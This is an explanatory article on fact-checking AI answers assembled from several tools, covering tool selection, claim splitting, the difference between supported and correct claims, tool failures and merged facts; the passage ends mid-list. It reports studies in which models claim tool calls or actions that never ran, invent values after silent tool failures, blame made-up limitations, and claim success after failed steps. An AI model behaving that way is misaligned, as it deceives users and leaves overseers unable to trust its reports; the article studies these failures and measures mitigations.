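# Truthfulness and fact-checking of AI answers built from several tools and sources

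## How an AI system builds an answer from several tools

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting numbers called weights, which store whatever the model retains from that training. Without other sources, the model can answer only from its weights, which don't contain this morning's share price or a firm's private records. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which can be almost any program that takes an input and returns a result, such as a web search, a database or a calculator. Whatever a tool returns, whether a web page, a number or an error message, is a tool output. A combined answer is a text that the model writes from two or more tool outputs.

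A combined answer can be false even when every tool works. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) observed in *ToolHACE* that most tests of tool use check whether the model picked the right tool and passed it valid arguments. Those tests don't check the text that the user reads.

### From the question to the cited text

Suppose a user asks how fast revenue grew last year at Aldermoor, a fictional pump maker. The system has three tools: a search over company filings, a financial database and a calculator.

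The model first chooses among the available tools based on their descriptions. Along with the question, the application sends each tool's name, a note on what it does and the inputs it takes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind a tool, only this description and, later, the result. A thin description therefore leaves much about the tool unspecified. Anthropic gives "Gets the stock price for a ticker" as an example of a poor one. When an application has hundreds or thousands of tools, a separate search program often narrows the list before the model chooses, as *BiasBusters* (2025) describes.

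The model may also choose not to use a tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that, by default, the model decides when to use tools and how many to use. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that Claude, the company's model, searches for things that are recent or likely to have changed and answers directly on established facts. So an answer can, by design, rest partly on tools and partly on training.

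Next the model writes the call, a short structured text with the tool's name and its inputs. For the database, the inputs might be Aldermoor's ticker symbol and the year 2025. Software can force the call into the right format, and OpenAI recommends always turning that option on, but a correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong year.

When a model calls a tool, ordinary software, not the model, carries out the call and adds the output to the conversation as a new message, usually as text. This output can contain much less than the source. In one set-up in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the model wrote its final answer from the titles, snippets and web addresses of the search results, without the pages themselves.

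With an output in front of it, the model either asks for another call or starts to answer. Anthropic puts single-fact questions at one to three searches and comparisons across several entities at ten or more. For Aldermoor, the filing search comes first and returns a passage from the annual report: revenue of $460 million for the year to June 2026. That is only one end of the comparison. The model then calls the database, which returns $400 million for the year to June 2025, and sends both figures to the calculator:

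(460 − 400) / 400 = 0.15

The system also has to select what to use, and it does some of this before the model reads any results. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model writes code that filters the results, and only what passes the filter enters its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The model does the rest of the selecting as it writes. A real annual report might also give revenue by region, by quarter and at constant exchange rates, and the model has to leave out those figures.

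The system then writes, "Aldermoor's revenue grew 15% in the year to June 2026, from $400 million to $460 million." Even when the tools have returned the right outputs, the text can differ from them at this point. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish between answers that contradict the output, add to it, leave out something the user needed, or claim an action that no available tool can perform.

The system adds citations last. Anthropic's web search cites a page for a stretch of text by giving the page's title, its address and up to 150 characters quoted from it. For Aldermoor, the system can link the $460 million to the annual report and the $400 million to the database record. It can't link the 15% to a page, because that figure comes from the division and appears in neither source.

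Everything in this example is correct. Both figures cover a full twelve months for the same company, in the same currency and under the same definition of revenue, and the calculator received them in the right order. But no single output establishes all of this; the calculator, for example, returned only 0.15, with no information about Aldermoor.

### Retrieval-augmented generation and deep research agents

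The simplest common version of this process is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for the question and a model writes an answer from them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the traditional form, in which the system fetches the passages most similar to the question. The system retrieves only once, and the model does not steer the search. RAG overlaps with tool use, since the search can itself be a tool that the model calls. Anthropic's *Search results* covers both documents returned by a tool call and documents fetched beforehand and included in the user's message.

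A deep research agent plans, searches and reads over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into four components: planning the queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer. Unlike standard RAG, which follows a fixed order, these systems can vary the order of their steps and base later searches on what earlier ones found.

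An answer can take many steps to build in Anthropic's system, which the company tested with its older Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off a context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then creates subagents, each with its own context window, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these findings and decides whether to create more subagents. For a direct comparison, Anthropic suggests two to four subagents making 10 to 15 tool calls each, so one report can draw on 20 to 60 tool outputs.

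A separate agent adds the citations in this system. It receives the documents and the report and works out where citations belong. Because it matches sentences to documents after the report is written, a citation does not record what the lead agent had in its context when it wrote the sentence, which may have been a subagent's summary.

### Claims

Checking any of this text starts with breaking it into claims, which are single statements that somebody can check by themselves. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, restrict the term to statements that evidence can show to be true or false, which leaves out opinions and advice.

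One sentence often contains several claims. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes a claim about each state, and only one might be true. Splitting has no natural end and can eventually produce claims like "California exists". *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has a more practical rule in its grading instructions, which is to split a conjunction when its parts could receive different verdicts.

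In the sample response in Anthropic's web search documentation, the quoted text supports only part of the sentence it is cited for. The sentence says that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and has a single citation. The quotation includes the date but breaks off without mentioning Petoskey. The cited page presumably gives the birthplace, but a reader who checks only the quotation can't confirm it.

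A claim also has to keep enough of its context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation of AI or health care might think it false, even though the original sentence was accurate. "Revenue grew 15%" also needs a company and a year. With those restored, the Aldermoor sentence splits into three claims, the third of which depends on the first two: revenue was $460 million in the year to June 2026, it was $400 million in the year before, and it grew by 15%.

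### Correct and supported

A claim is correct if it is true, whatever the sources contain. It is supported if the tool outputs or cited sources back it, whether or not they are right. The table below illustrates the difference with materials from an experiment in *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) that used one-sentence documents. The models were instructed to follow a relevant document even against their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Three of the cells follow the paper's illustration of the design. The fourth, with Lyon, is invented because the experiment had no such case.

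| Question: what is the capital of France? | Supported by the document | Not supported by the document |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Document: "The capital of France is Paris." Answer: Paris. | Document: "Snow melted slowly on the hills." Answer: Paris. |
| **False** | Document: "The capital of France is Tokyo." Answer: Tokyo. | Document: "Snow melted slowly on the hills." Answer: Lyon. |

When a document says Tokyo but the correct answer is Paris, someone who checks answers only against the document will accept Tokyo and reject Paris, which the AI system recalled from memory. Someone who checks only against the facts will do the reverse. Neither is exactly wrong, because the first is measuring whether the answer matches the document and the second whether it is true.

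In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turned the two standards into rules for marking a whole answer as a hallucination. Let R be the reference text and c any claim in the answer.

- Faithfulness rule: mark the answer if, for some c, R does not establish c.
- Factual-correctness rule: mark the answer if, for some c, R contradicts c, or c is a specific factual claim and untrue.

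The two rules give the same result in most ordinary cases, but they differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks (the top-right cell). The first rule flags the detail and the second accepts it. Valjakka and colleagues were concerned with reference answers that are correct but short. If the reference itself may be wrong, the rules also differ on the Tokyo example, which the first accepts and the second flags.

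People labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and language models then judged the same answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, prompting the judge to assess correctness rather than faithfulness brought its verdicts closer to the human labels and produced a smaller excess of false alarms.

"Unsupported" also covers two situations. *EvoTrustRAG* labels a claim as contradicted when the retrieved text supports an incompatible value, and as lacking enough information when the text neither establishes the claim nor conflicts with it. The Aldermoor answer would be contradicted if the database had returned $410 million for 2025, and would lack enough information if the database had returned nothing.

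A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a claim stated as fact that is false or unsupported. This covers three of the four combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported, including the true but unsupported claim about Paris, which would mislead nobody. Narrower definitions are common. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which diverge from the prompt or the supplied material, and concludes that the field is still settling its categories. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes limiting the term to confident errors, so that a wrong answer with an honest expression of doubt would no longer count. A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

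Two narrower terms, fabrication and misattribution, cause less trouble. A fabrication is a claim with no basis in anything the tools returned. If the Aldermoor answer said that demand in Asia caused the growth, and none of the three outputs mentioned Asia, that claim would be a fabrication even if it were true. A misattribution is a claim credited to a source that does not support it. Citing the passage that contains only the 2026 figure as the source for the $400 million would be a misattribution, even though the $400 million is correct and the database supports it.

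### Why the text does not show where its words came from

It would help if the model's prose marked which words came from a tool and which from training. It does not, and the reason lies in how the model writes. In a formula that Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, set out, C is the supplied material, X the question and y₁, y₂ and so on the successive tokens of the answer Y:

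p(Y | C, X) = p(y₁ | C, X) × p(y₂ | C, X, y₁) × p(y₃ | C, X, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each next token depends on the supplied material, the question, the text so far and the model's weights. The calculation has no separate term for content taken from the document, and the model outputs each token without a label showing where it came from.

When a fetched document overlaps with a model's training data, the model can produce identical text by reading the document or by recalling what it learned. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that it is then impossible to tell which happened from the output alone. Several automatic methods work roughly by removing the document and checking whether the answer changes. If the model already knew the fact, removing the document may change very little, and Trinh and colleagues found that such methods gave unreliable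 scores in this situation. A low score can mean that the passage was irrelevant, or that it was good evidence for something the model already knew.

Another way to find out which source an answer came from is to ask the model. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, swapping or deleting the document after the model had answered but before they asked about its source. On their short factual questions, this changed none of the replies about the source. When they instead copied in the internal state that the model had stored while answering in a different run, the reply followed the copied state in every run they counted. So the replies drew on information stored while the model produced its answer, and rereading the document had no visible effect. The experiment does not establish how accurate such replies are in general.

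A model's internal states can show whether it drew an answer from memory or from the context it was given. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the internal states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished the two sources with scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A user reading the Aldermoor answer can't see those states. If the company's 2025 accounts had been in the training data, the $400 million could have come from there instead of the database, and the sentence would read the same.

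## What models report when a tool fails or its result is misread

Before a model can combine several results, it has to get one result from one tool and report it accurately. If a user asks for Aldermoor's 2025 revenue, the model might call the wrong tool or give a figure without calling any tool. The database might fail, or it might return $400 million and the model might write $440 million. In each case, the user could get the same kind of confident sentence, with a company, a year and a figure.

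### Calling the wrong tool, or one that does not exist

Papers on this stage often use the term "tool hallucination" for a bad tool call, although the call isn't yet a false claim. Software may reject a call to a tool that does not exist, and the model can then try again, but a bad call that goes through is more dangerous.

A model chooses tools by name and description, so changing a name can change its choice. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* on about 1,000 queries, each with a list of tools that included a correct one. With the original names, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, picked a wrong or non-existent tool for 22.7% of queries. The rate rose to 50.4% when the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. Four stronger recent models made fewer errors, but their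 rates also rose, from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%.

The researchers' explanation is that models habitually use certain tool names. They removed the tool list, asked each model for a tool call ten times per query, and recorded the most common tool name. That name accounted for an average of 61% to 78% of attempts, depending on the model. Errors stayed low when the real tool matched the habitual name, but otherwise increased with the strength of the habit.

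Methods for reducing tool errors can fail when the tools are renamed or described differently. Qi and colleagues reproduced five published methods, all tuned on the original tool definitions. With those definitions, the methods cut errors by an average of 8.0 percentage points. In five other set-ups, which used new names, rewritten descriptions, renamed inputs, a mixture of these changes or similar-looking decoys, errors rose by an average of about 2.7 points. Across all six set-ups, none of the methods had a lower average error rate than the unmodified model. On Llama, for example, a retraining method called Gorilla cut errors from 22.7% to 13.2% with the original names but raised them from 50.4% to 58.9% with new ones.

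Qi and colleagues found that the five methods strengthened the models' existing habits. Their own method makes the model give more weight to the tool definitions in its context whenever its internal states suggest a conflict with a habit. This lowered the error rate after the swap to 8.6% on Llama. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

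Sometimes no suitable tool is available, and the model should say so. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, took 296 tools, wrote requests that only those tools could answer, and then withheld the tools. In one version, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second model judged the responses and counted a hallucination whenever a response treated the missing tool as available or answered the question anyway. In one case, a small Qwen model wrote that it had used a restaurant address tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

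The study's main finding is about training that improves reasoning. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that required tools. They trained it both with and without a requirement to write out its reasoning before each tool call.

| Version of the model | Hallucination rate, no tools | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
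|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training on school mathematics without tools also increased hallucination. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied more to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned first also learned the ordinary tasks much better than the other trained version, which may explain part of the difference in hallucination.

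In their comparisons of released models, the rate was higher for the reasoning model in every pair, but the size of the gap varied widely. Without tools, the rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. For Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, it was 1.0% in the standard version and 4.4% in the reasoning version. The jump to 90% is therefore a poor guide to large models, though the small increases are still a drawback.

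Explicitly telling the trained Qwen model not to use tools it had not been given lowered its rate of tool hallucination when it had no tools from 90.2% to only 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

A model can also call the right tool with the wrong input. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, altered one input in the first call of a task, for example replacing London with Manchester or one patient's number with another's. The altered input was valid, so the tool returned a correct result for the wrong input. Seven models did the same tasks with and without the alteration, giving 1,085 pairs of runs. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed a format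 check, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice the mismatch and repeat the call with the correct input.

### Stating a result without calling a tool

Gurram's study also measured how often 13 models reported a tool result when no tool had run. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services and medical records. These false reports were largely caused by the software around the models.

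In this software, a model requested a tool by writing a line that began with "Action:". After the software ran the tool and returned the output, the model was supposed to write a line that began with "Final Answer:". But nothing made the model stop after its request, and the most likely text to follow a request for the weather in Mumbai is an answer to it. The software prioritized final answers, so when it found one, it ended the task without running the tool. The nine commercial models had 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written the request and the final answer in a single response.

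GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B stated a result or claimed an action without any tool output in 0% of runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5%, and Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter open model, had the highest rate at 42.5%. These figures are lower bounds because Gurram identified the cases with fixed rules, which rarely flagged a run wrongly but missed about a third of the runs that a judge model flagged.

The rates describe these models in this software. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with it, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in function calling. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier. Gurram suggests making the model stop after each tool request, or rejecting any final answer that follows a request the software has not carried out.

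Ordinary scoring can miss invented tool results. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the unaltered tasks that Gurram could verify. It scored 63.4% under a program that looked for words from a reference text, because an invented forecast for Mumbai still mentions Mumbai. Its score was 5.6% under Gurram's checker, which recomputed what the tools should have returned.

### When the tool fails

A tool can fail even when the model calls it correctly. Some failures come with a signal, such as an error status or a timeout message. In a silent failure, the call reports success but returns nothing usable.

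Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a test around this distinction in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Its 1,024 items cover eight types of failure in each of 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, flights and medical results. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The accounts and patients were invented, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The software forced the model to call the tool and returned the same unusable output on every retry.

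Each response received one of four labels. Suppose the banking tool reports success but returns the balance as "#Zx!!".

- **Honest report:** the response gives no balance and explains that the service returned something unreadable.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** the response gives no balance but blames an invented rule or limitation, such as having no access to account balances, when the tool provides exactly that.
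- **Hedged:** the response gives a value and warns that it may be unreliable.
- **Fabrication:** the response gives a value without a warning. It may invent one, such as $4,182.30, or repeat "#Zx!!" as though it were the balance.

Sethi and colleagues call a response dishonest if it is a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal. They use "fabrication" more broadly than usual, since it includes repeating "#Zx!!" even though that string came from the tool.

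The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a short prompt, of the kind a business might use, that told it to base its answer on the value returned by the tool. The headline rate covers 688 of the 1,024 items. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal on those grounds could be truthful. On the 688, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21%. Nearly all were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

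| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| The value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | Success | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | Success | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
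| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The average across the six silent types is 18.8%. Rates were highest when something unusable appeared where the answer should have been. In these figures, repeating "[REDACTED]" as a balance counts the same as inventing a sum of money, though it would mislead fewer people. Models almost never gave explicit warnings, and only one of 5,111 responses was labeled hedged.

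The prompt affected the rate less than the signal did. The rate was still 10.17% without the instruction to rely on the tool's value. Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three agent-building packages and found rates of 24.67% for CrewAI, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 12.06% for smolagents, although they used a simpler procedure for the first two. They examined the prompts of nine such packages in total, and none included instructions for what the model should do after a tool failure.

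Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, went through a smaller set of tests. Compared with the neutral prompt, the business-style prompt increased fabrication by 17.49, 6.24 and 15.33 percentage points respectively. An instruction to verify the tool's result reduced fabrication in all three, though the reduction was statistically significant in only two. Smaller models had higher fabrication rates overall.

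Despite the zeros in the table, a visible error is not enough to prevent a false report when the user pushes for an answer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a necessary step, such as opening an attachment or running a program, had already failed, and showed them the record of the failure. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses claimed that something had succeeded when it had not. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, both much newer than the models Sethi and colleagues tested.

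In the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, which included Sonnet 5 and Terra, the rate of these errors reached 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice and was also high when the prompt encouraged the model to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or suggested an expected answer. The zeros in Sethi and colleagues' table fit this pattern, since their questions only asked for a value. However, the tasks differed between conditions, so wording may not account for the whole difference.

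### Requiring the model to state whether the tool worked

Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced dishonest responses by adding a three-sentence instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model must write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. It must write FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value, including when the result was empty, redacted, unreadable or of the wrong kind.

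With this instruction, the dishonest share fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 responses to 6. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. The share was 6.54% when the prompt only added an instruction to verify the result, and 4.51% when that instruction replaced the one to rely on the tool's value. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model having a named alternative to answering. When told to check the result, the model is still prompted for a value, whereas the status line gives it something definite to write when there is none.

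The instruction helped less with the packages' own prompts. On the eight systems reserved for the final test, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

Other software can also use the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, its answer was an honest report more than 99.6% of the time. When it left the line out, between 45.8% and 49.1% of responses were fabrications. A simple text search could therefore block any answer whose status line is missing or reads FAILED, before later steps use an invented value.

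A similar approach worked in Zhu and colleagues' test, where the model had to fill in four fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. False claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% with a general instruction to be transparent. The share of useful responses, such as those that explained how to proceed, rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

Neither experiment tested whether these instructions cause errors when tools work. Every call in both had failed, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have done very well. A business would also need to know how often the status line leads a model to reject a good result.

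There are other reasons to be careful with the 0.87%. It comes from one model, since the three additional models were never tested with the status line. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was from the same family as the model it judged, and language models tend to favour text like their own. One person checked a sample of 30 labels and agreed with the judge on 94.4% of the items within the tools' stated purpose. The judge had caught all ten fabrications in the sample. This suggests that it handles obvious cases well, but the sample is too small to settle differences of a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues had people label all 3,600 of their responses but did not report having a second person label any of them independently.

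### Silent failures in commercial services

These experiments used simulated tools, so the results cannot show how real tools fail. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested live commercial services instead. In one service, which searches for people by job and company size, a search for the seniority level "vp" found 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" found none because the service did not recognise the term, yet both calls returned the web's standard code for success.

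The service could also ignore part of a request. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of the expected "51,200", they got 160,884 results, the same number as with no size limit. This kind of error may be harder to notice than an empty result, because the list is long, the people are real, and nothing in it shows that many of them work at companies of the wrong size.

The way a service described its inputs largely predicted whether a faulty call would produce an error or fail silently. When the description gave the rule in a form that software can check, such as a fixed list of permitted values, all 111 faulty calls produced an error, nearly always from the checking software of Monid, the intermediary that carried the calls. When the rule appeared only in a sentence written for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. These counts exclude faulty calls that the service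 handled correctly anyway. The researchers are affiliated with Monid and tested only services available through it, so the proportions may not hold for commercial services in general.

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary questions to answer with such services. In 94 runs, the model ended up with an empty result because the service did not recognise a term. In 41% of these runs, the model told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One model replied from memory that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". The models tried another term in only 11 runs and never found one that worked. When Li and colleagues put the permitted terms into the part of the description that software can check, the most troublesome input failed in none of 89 attempts, whereas it had previously failed in all 88.

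The 41% is much higher than the 8.1% that Sethi and colleagues found for empty results, possibly because the questions differed. An account must have a balance, so an empty result is plainly a failure. But if a user asks how many people fit a description, zero is a possible answer, and nothing in the output distinguishes a true zero from a search that the service failed to interpret.

### Misreporting a result that the tool returned correctly

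Even when a tool returns good data, the model still has to find the right item and put it into words. Many tools return JSON, a text format with labelled fields that can contain other fields. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on extracting information from such outputs and found the task difficult even for the leading models of the time. The choice of processing method changed performance by 3% to 50%, and the best method depended on the size and nature of the output and on how much reasoning the question required.

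In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov and colleagues collected 9,163 final answers from four small open models, each written after a tool had returned its output. Two judge models looked for errors, and a third reviewed every answer that both had flagged, plus a sample of their disagreements. This process identified errors in 2,155 answers, or about 24%.

That percentage is a rough estimate. Nobody resolved 85% of the disagreements between the judges, which could make the estimate too low. The judges also saw only the first 2,500 characters of each tool output, so they might have wrongly flagged facts that appeared later in the output.

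The table below shows how the errors divide into the four classes in *ToolHACE* and how well two detectors located the faulty words in a separate test set. Kimi 2.6 is a general model that received only instructions, and Qwen3.5-2B is a small model trained on *ToolHACE* examples. The scores are F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the percentage of flagged passages that were real errors and R is the percentage of real errors that the detector flagged. A perfect score is 100.

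| Error class | What the answer does | Share of errors | Kimi 2.6 | Trained Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration | Leaves out something the question required | 32.7% | – | – |
| Overgeneration | Adds content with no support in the output | 29.8% | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Missing tool | Claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | 23.3% | 73.6 | 81.6 |
| Answer mismatch | Contradicts the output | 14.2% | 56.1 | 71.8 |

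Direct contradictions, such as a wrong revenue figure, were the least common class and the hardest to locate. Omissions were the most common, and with an omission there is no incorrect text to mark. At detecting whether an answer omitted something, Kimi scored 58.1 and the trained model scored 93.3. The boundary between the two middle classes is uncertain because the judges' instructions defined "missing tool" loosely enough to include any unsupported fact.

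Detectors trained on answers written from retrieved documents scored at most 44.3 at locating errors in answers built from database records, well below general models with no special training. A checker built for document-based answers therefore can't be assumed to work on answers built from database records.

The trained model's results may be too favourable. It averaged 95.4, against 65.9 for Kimi, when it only had to decide whether an answer contained an error and of what kind. But Ivanov and colleagues built most of the dataset by editing answers or tool outputs to create errors, and a detector can learn to recognise the editing. At one stage, 99% of the "missing tool" examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". The researchers removed that pattern and another based on length, but the training and test examples still came from the same procedures, so the trained detector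 may do worse on errors that arise naturally.

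## How true findings combine into a false statement

A model can report every tool output accurately and still combine them into a false answer. Researchers often score a long text by checking each claim separately and reporting the percentage that pass, as the widely used measure FActScore does. Chiang and Lee (2024) pointed out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that such scores rest on the assumption that a text is true as a whole if each of its claims is true.

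The assumption fails because a text also implies how its claims relate. Readers take for granted that two figures in one sentence are in the same currency, that two facts under one name concern the same person, and that an event mentioned later in a paragraph happened later. Checking each claim separately can miss these implied relations.

### Mixed units, dates and definitions

Suppose a user asks how fast revenue grew in 2025 at Tarnbeck, a fictional valve maker. The company's filing gives revenue of $540 million for 2025, and a financial database gives €450 million for 2024. The model sends the two numbers to the calculator without their currencies:

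(540 − 450) / 450 = 0.20

The answer says that revenue grew 20%. But at $1.08 per euro, revenue in 2024 was $486 million, and the correct calculation is:

(540 − 486) / 486 = 0.111

Revenue therefore grew 11.1%. Yet each input passes when someone checks it separately:

| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $540 million in 2025 | Filing | Correct |
| Revenue was €450 million in 2024 | Database | Correct |
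| 540 is 20% more than 450 | Calculator | Correct |
| Revenue grew 20% | No single output | False |

A checker who repeats the division will get 20% again. To find the error, the checker has to go back to the filing and the database and compare the currencies, which were not included in the calculator's input. If the answer said that revenue rose "from $450 million", a careful comparison with the database would expose the mistake, but the percentage alone gives no such clue.

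The size of the error depends on the exchange rate. If a is the dollar figure, b the euro figure and r the number of dollars per euro, then:

1 + reported growth = a / b = r × (1 + true growth)

For Tarnbeck, 1.20 = 1.08 × 1.111. With the same change in the exchange rate, a company that had not grown would appear to have grown 8%. That figure is ordinary enough not to look suspicious, whereas confusing dollars with yen would give an absurd result that most readers would question.

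Converting the currency also requires the right rate. Revenue comes in throughout the year, so an average rate for 2024 makes sense. If the year-end rate had been $1.04 per euro, using it would have turned €450 million into $468 million and given growth of 15.4%.

Mismatched dates and definitions can cause the same problem. The year to June 2025 and the calendar year 2025 share only six months, though a database might label both "2025". One source might report revenue before refunds and another after them. Both figures can be correct, but part of the difference between them would come from the definitions.

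*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research was asked to estimate the Chinese urban rail market for carbon contact strips, which trains use to draw power from overhead lines. The agent assumed that urban trains replace the strips about six times a year, or once every 100,000 km, a figure it took from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It also cited a 2023 paper about wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but took no replacement rate from it. The figure may well be right for high-speed trains, but the agent had no evidence that it applied to metros.

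### Two people or firms with one name

When Chiang and Lee asked Llama 2 13B Chat, a small open model, for a biography of Dick Hanley, it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. Each fact the model gave has support on one page or the other, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore even though it describes a man who never existed.

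Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names from Wikipedia, shared by an average of 4.6 entries each. For each name, a search program retrieved five passages of about 100 words, and the model wrote a biography from them with citations. The passages included their page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model often had enough information to tell the people apart.

To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee changed FActScore so that it groups claims by person. They called the new measure D-FActScore:

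FActScore = (1 / |A|) × Σ [C supports a], over all claims a in A

D-FActScore = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ supports a], over all claims a in each group Aᵢ

Here A is the list of claims, |A| is the number of claims, and C is all of Wikipedia. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. Each group Aᵢ contains the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one individual, and Cᵢ is the Wikipedia page of the real person who best matches the group.

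For Hanley's two dates alone, the FActScore is 2/2, or 100%, because Wikipedia supports both. But a reader would assign both dates to one man. If the best match is the swimmer's page, which supports only the birth date, the D-FActScore is 1/2, or 50%. The score would not drop for a biography that clearly described two Dick Hanleys, because its facts would form two groups, each checked against its own page.

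Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. In the table, the scores are percentages and the last two columns are averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
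| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu when annotators checked claims separately, but lower when they grouped the claims by person. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages. Copying keeps each fact accurate but doesn't separate facts about different people. ChatGPT's two scores were closer together because it usually described roughly as many people as its facts were about.

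Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version of the measure and ran it on all 500 names. Llama 2 70B scored 86.4, barely above the 13B version's 86.0. But the automatic version missed some of the merging, so it scored too high. On the biographies that people had also scored, it gave the 13B model 86.4, while people gave it 78.4.

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" The models often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people.

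There appears to be no published rerun of Chiang and Lee's test on newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, who studied agents that look through several products, bookings or accounts before writing an answer about one of them. They counted an error when the answer made a claim about the chosen item that the item's own record did not support, and the claim also met one of three conditions:

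- **Wrong item:** the claim is true of another item that the agent looked at.
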